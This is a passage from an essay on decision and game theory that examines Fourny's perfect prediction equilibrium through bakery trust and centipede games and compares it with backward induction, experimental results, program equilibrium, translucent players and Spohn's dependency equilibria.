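| 1 | Peter | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Mary | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | Peter | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | Mary | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | Peter | 5 | 3 |

Backward induction and perfect prediction give different answers. Under backward induction, Mary would take at turn 4, so Peter would take at turn 3, and so on back to the start, where he takes a single dollar.

At turn 1 Peter can secure 1 by taking the pot, so he would do that if he foresaw an ending that left him with 0. This rules out Mary taking at turn 2. All the other later endings bring him more than 1, so he leaves the pot. Mary then has to leave it too, because she can no longer take it. At turn 3 Peter can secure 3, which rules out Mary taking at turn 4, so he leaves the pot and gets 5 at the end. The result is (5,3), which both prefer to (1,0).

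These are also the numbers for the first five stops on Adam and Eve's walk in Hollis's story. When the last stop is included, a couple following the rules walks to E, where Adam stops with 5 because he would get only 4 at the end of the trail. Keeping their promise in Hollis's story would have meant walking to the end.

In the bakery with the bun, Peter can reward a payment by adding a bun that costs him 1. He gives the loaf, Mary pays, and he keeps the bun, so the players are not being kind to each other. He keeps it because nobody who moved earlier would have prevented that ending. This game has a tie, since Peter ends with 0 whether he gives nothing or adds the bun, but the answer is the same if we make either ending slightly better for him. With the same adjustment for ties, the two-loaf exchange ends with two loaves and two payments.

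### The theorem, and a game in which Mary does worse

Fourny and colleagues prove that a finite game with perfect information, no chance moves and no ties has exactly one perfect prediction equilibrium if all its players reason this way and know that the others do. They also prove that this equilibrium is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other ending is better for both players. They state these results for two players and note that the results extend to more.

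At every move, at least one ending survives, because neither rule can discard the player's favorite. The surviving endings also all follow the same action. If they followed two different actions, the worst of them would be worse for the player than every survivor after the other action, so the first rule would have discarded it.

The proof of Pareto optimality is similar. Suppose both players preferred some discarded ending to the surviving one. At some move, a player discarded that ending because he preferred even the worst ending that remained after another action. The surviving ending is at least as good for him as that worst one, or he would have discarded it too. He therefore prefers the surviving ending to the discarded one, which contradicts the assumption.

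Pareto optimality does not guarantee that both players do better than under backward induction. An appendix to the same paper covers games like this one:

```
Peter
 ├── stops ....................... (1, 1)
 └── continues ── Mary
               ├── takes ......... (0, 2)
               └── yields ........ (2, 0)
```

Under backward induction, Peter expects Mary to take if he continues, so he stops and both get 1. Perfect prediction rules out (0,2), the outcome where Mary takes, because Peter would have foreseen it and stopped. He therefore continues, and Mary has to yield and gets 0, her worst possible result.

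The two players' preferences can combine in 18 ways in a game of this shape, and the two theories give the same outcome in 15 of them. One of the other three is the baker's exchange, where both players gain from perfect prediction. In the other two, Mary does worse with perfect prediction, and in one of these she gets her worst outcome instead of her best.

This example separates two ideas that lead to the same choice in the bakery. In the bakery, Mary pays if she asks what she would have got had Peter foreseen each of her choices. If she asks the same question here, she finds that yielding brings her 0. Had she been going to take, Peter would have foreseen it and stopped, and she would have got 1. She should therefore be someone who takes, and the game should end at (1,1), as backward induction predicts.

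Fourny and colleagues reach (2,0) because their Mary discards taking as inconsistent with her having the move, and does whatever is left. She does not compare yielding with what would have happened otherwise. It is hard to see why a rational person would want to reason like that, since a predictor who knew that she would refuse to yield would have treated her better. Making the comparison gives her a reason to pay for bread without requiring her to give up everything whenever Peter could have stopped earlier. It leads to (1,1) in both games, and that outcome is Pareto-optimal in both.

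Gauthier's later theory gives the same result as the comparison in this case. He would not hold Mary to an assurance that left her worse off than if she had never given it.

### With the loaf in her hands

Causal decision theorists see no reason for Mary to think that not paying would mean she had never got the loaf, since she already has it. They say that the probability that Peter gave it to her is 1 whatever she does next, so she gets 2 by walking off and 1 by paying. They can admit that customers who reason like Fourny's Mary take home more bread, but they say, like Parfit, that people sometimes profit from being irrational.

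One reply, from Fourny, is that the link need not be real as long as the players believe they predict each other correctly in every possible world. He suggests that honest people may believe this. Someone who sincerely thinks that everyone can tell what she is thinking is less likely to betray them. He compares her to a young child who lies badly because she assumes other people know whatever she knows.

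That could explain why some people pay, but it doesn't show that they are right to pay. Mary could test her belief by walking towards the door. If the loaf stays in her bag, she has learned that Peter does not predict her perfectly. Her belief also doesn't help her unless Peter knows about it, since he gives her the loaf only if he expects her to act on that belief.

Fourny's second reply compares independence to Euclid's parallel postulate. Mathematicians can accept the postulate and get ordinary geometry, or replace it and get another geometry that is just as consistent. Fourny likewise regards independence as an assumption that a rational player may accept or refuse. He wants to add a second theory alongside standard game theory, not to replace it.

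The comparison works against him once the theory is about actual people. Both geometries are consistent, but surveyors cannot choose which one fits the ground they are measuring. Likewise, whether Peter would have kept his loaf depends on Peter, not on which axiom a customer prefers. If he serves everyone who comes in, a customer who means to cheat still gets her loaf.

In a third reply, *Nashian game theory is incompatible with quantum physics* (Baczyk and Fourny, 2023), the authors point out that if someone had chosen differently, different earlier events would have caused her to. Anyone who thinks that choices have causes can accept this. Mary might have walked off if she had slept badly or seen a higher price in the window. But for the gift to have been different too, Peter would have had to notice the difference and respond to it, which he could not have done if her mood had changed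 only on her way out.

Fourny also suggests imagining that the player cannot tell whether she is making the real decision or is a simulation in the predictor's mind. This is a better argument, because the simulated Mary's decision really would cause Peter to give or keep the loaf. But then a causal decision theorist also has a reason to pay, without dropping the assumption that the past is independent of the choice. The baker would also have to imagine his customers in enough detail that they could not tell whether they were real, which is a lot to require.

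Fourny uses a weaker definition of free choice than usual, which requires only that for each option there is some possible world in which the player takes it. Even by this definition, Mary does not seem to have a free choice about paying, because if Peter predicts perfectly and both are rational in every possible world, there is no world in which she takes the loaf without paying.

*Kripke Semantics of the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium* (Fourny, 2018) faces the same problem in a version of the theory for players who choose without seeing each other's moves. Fourny calls his own assumption that the players know everything relevant in every possible world "outrageously unrealistic". To make room for choices that could never happen, he lets the players' grasp of logic weaken as they consider more remote possibilities. He conjectures that no model can combine complete knowledge of the facts,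 perfect logic and rationality in every possible world. His theory therefore gives up perfect logic in some worlds, while the standard theory gives up a different idealisation.

### Whether this is Stalnaker's objection

Fourny and colleagues present their theory as a way out of the backward induction paradox. The theory does not specify what players would do at points they do not reach, so nobody has to explain a surprising move. They also write that their term "counterfactual independence" means the same thing as Stalnaker's "epistemic independence".

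Their assumption differs from Stalnaker's, which concerns evidence. In the two-loaf exchange, Stalnaker's assumption means that Peter learns nothing about Mary's next choice from her last one. Theirs is that the past would have been the same whatever she chose. Someone could reject Stalnaker's assumption and keep theirs by believing that a customer who pays today is more likely to pay tomorrow, but that Peter would have given today's loaf whatever the customer was going to do.

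They also have different consequences. Stalnaker's argument leaves the prediction for a single loaf as it was, whereas rejecting counterfactual independence overturns it.

Fourny's later work supports keeping them apart. He insists that his decision theory differs from evidential decision theory because "if I did this, that would be so" is not the same as "given that I do this, that is probably so". He argues, using Lewis's idea of nearness, that if two things are statistically unrelated, neither would have been different if the other had been. But this doesn't establish that if two things are correlated, one would have been different if the other had been. Fisher's genetic trait would create a strong correlation between smoking and cancer, yet a smoker who quit would still have the same genes.

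### The theory and the experiments

Fourny accepts that we have to learn from experience whether a theory of games describes real players. For players with Peter's and Mary's preferences, the theory predicts that every baker gives and every customer pays. In the yes-or-no trust games, many sellers refused to trust and many trusted buyers kept the money.

In the centipede games with a growing sum, perfect prediction implies that nobody ever stops. The reasoning is the same as for take-or-leave. At every turn, a player would have prevented the ending in which the other takes the money next, so both keep passing to the end. If the players care only about money, we can compare this with backward induction directly:

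| Experiment | Games | Stopped at the first move, as backward induction predicts | Never stopped, as perfect prediction implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKelvey and Palfrey | 662 | 37 | 23 |
| Levitt and colleagues | 102 | 4 | 7 |

Each theory gets between 3% and 7% of these games right. Most pairs stopped somewhere in between, which neither predicts.

Fourny's theorem assumes that all the players reason in the same way and know it. He could answer that the population is mixed, since some people take one box in Newcomb's problem and others take both, but then the theorem would not apply, and a baker who meets both kinds of customer would again have to estimate how many will pay. A mixture can also fit any payment rate, so the theory needs a way to identify which customers reason as it assumes before they reach the counter.

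Fourny and colleagues suggest asking people what they would do in Newcomb's problem. An experimenter could ask participants this, have them rank the endings of a trust game, and let them play it some weeks later. If the theory is right, among people who say they would rather keep the money, those who would take one box should pay much more often than those who would take two.

Two results suggest that perfect prediction is not the main reason people pay. In Drucker and colleagues' online experiment, second movers whose money came from the experimenters did not return significantly less than those whose partners had trusted them. The theory gives the first group no reason to return anything, since no first mover's choice could have depended on theirs. Stricter anonymity also made Cox and Deck's buyers less honest, but it should not have affected a buyer who paid because she thought the seller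 had foreseen her choice.

### Programs that read each other

Mary's choice can be linked to Peter's without perfect foresight. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before acting. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Neither player gains by submitting a different program, because the other player's program would then defect.

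In the bakery, Peter's program could read "give the loaf if Mary's program would pay for it, and otherwise keep it". Mary's best reply is a program that pays, and Peter can then do no better than to give. This makes honest trade a Nash equilibrium, though the programs could also refuse to deal with each other. *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (Fourny, 2019) summarises the general result that such programs can bring about any outcome that gives each player at least what he could guarantee himself. In this game, that allows (1,1) and (0,0) but excludes (−1,2).

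Fourny notes that the reasoning behind these programs is still standard. Each player considers changing her own program while the other's stays the same. Peter's program responds to Mary's because hers already exists and he can read it, so her code causes the gift in the ordinary way. This gives her a commitment that the bare exchange rules out. If she could replace her program after the loaf arrived, she would again be unable to commit to paying.

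### Players who give themselves away

People sometimes reveal what they mean to do, even though they cannot read each other's code. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass call such players *translucent*. If Mary considers changing her plan, she has to allow for the chance that Peter would notice and change his. As with Gauthier's readable characters, she does better by planning to pay if the chance that Peter would notice a plan to cheat is more than half.

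Halpern and Pass do not assume any particular probability. For them, a player rejects a strategy only if its best result is worse for her than the worst result of some other strategy. Mary's plan to pay brings her 1 at best, and her plan to keep her money brings her 0 at worst, so she need not reject the plan to pay, although it failed the ordinary test of weak dominance. Peter need not reject either of his strategies. If we also require that nobody ends with less than he could guarantee himself, (−1,2) is ruled out, and both honest trade and no trade remain.

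Fourny gets a single answer by repeating the test. Once (−1,2) is eliminated, giving guarantees Peter 1, so he would no longer accept 0, and only (1,1) remains. Fourny assumes more about the players than Halpern and Pass do. Halpern and Pass assume that if one player changed her strategy, the others would still be rational. Fourny also assumes that she herself would still be rational and that everyone would know what she was doing.

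### Correlated choices

Two players may also make matching choices because they think alike. Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1983 that perfectly rational players in a prisoner's dilemma must reach the same conclusion because they face the same problem, and that they should therefore compare only mutual cooperation with mutual defection, and cooperate. Fourny presents his theory as extending this idea to games where the players' positions differ. The argument is weaker there. Bill and Rose can each treat their own reasoning about the caps as evidence of the other's, but Peter never has to decide whether to pay for a loaf he already holds.

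The German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn allowed for correlations of any strength. In a *dependency equilibrium*, the players' choices have a joint probability distribution, and each player judges an action by how likely the other's choices are given that action. Suppose Peter almost always gives to customers who plan to pay, and gives with probability *c* to those who plan to keep their money. Planning to pay is worth about 1 to Mary, and planning to keep her money is worth 2*c*. Honest trade is a dependency equilibrium if *c* is no more than one half. No trade is also a dependency equilibrium.

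The calculation works for Mary while she is still on her way to the shop. Once Peter has handed her the loaf, the probability that he gives it is 1 whatever she does next, and by Spohn's rule keeping her money is again worth 2.
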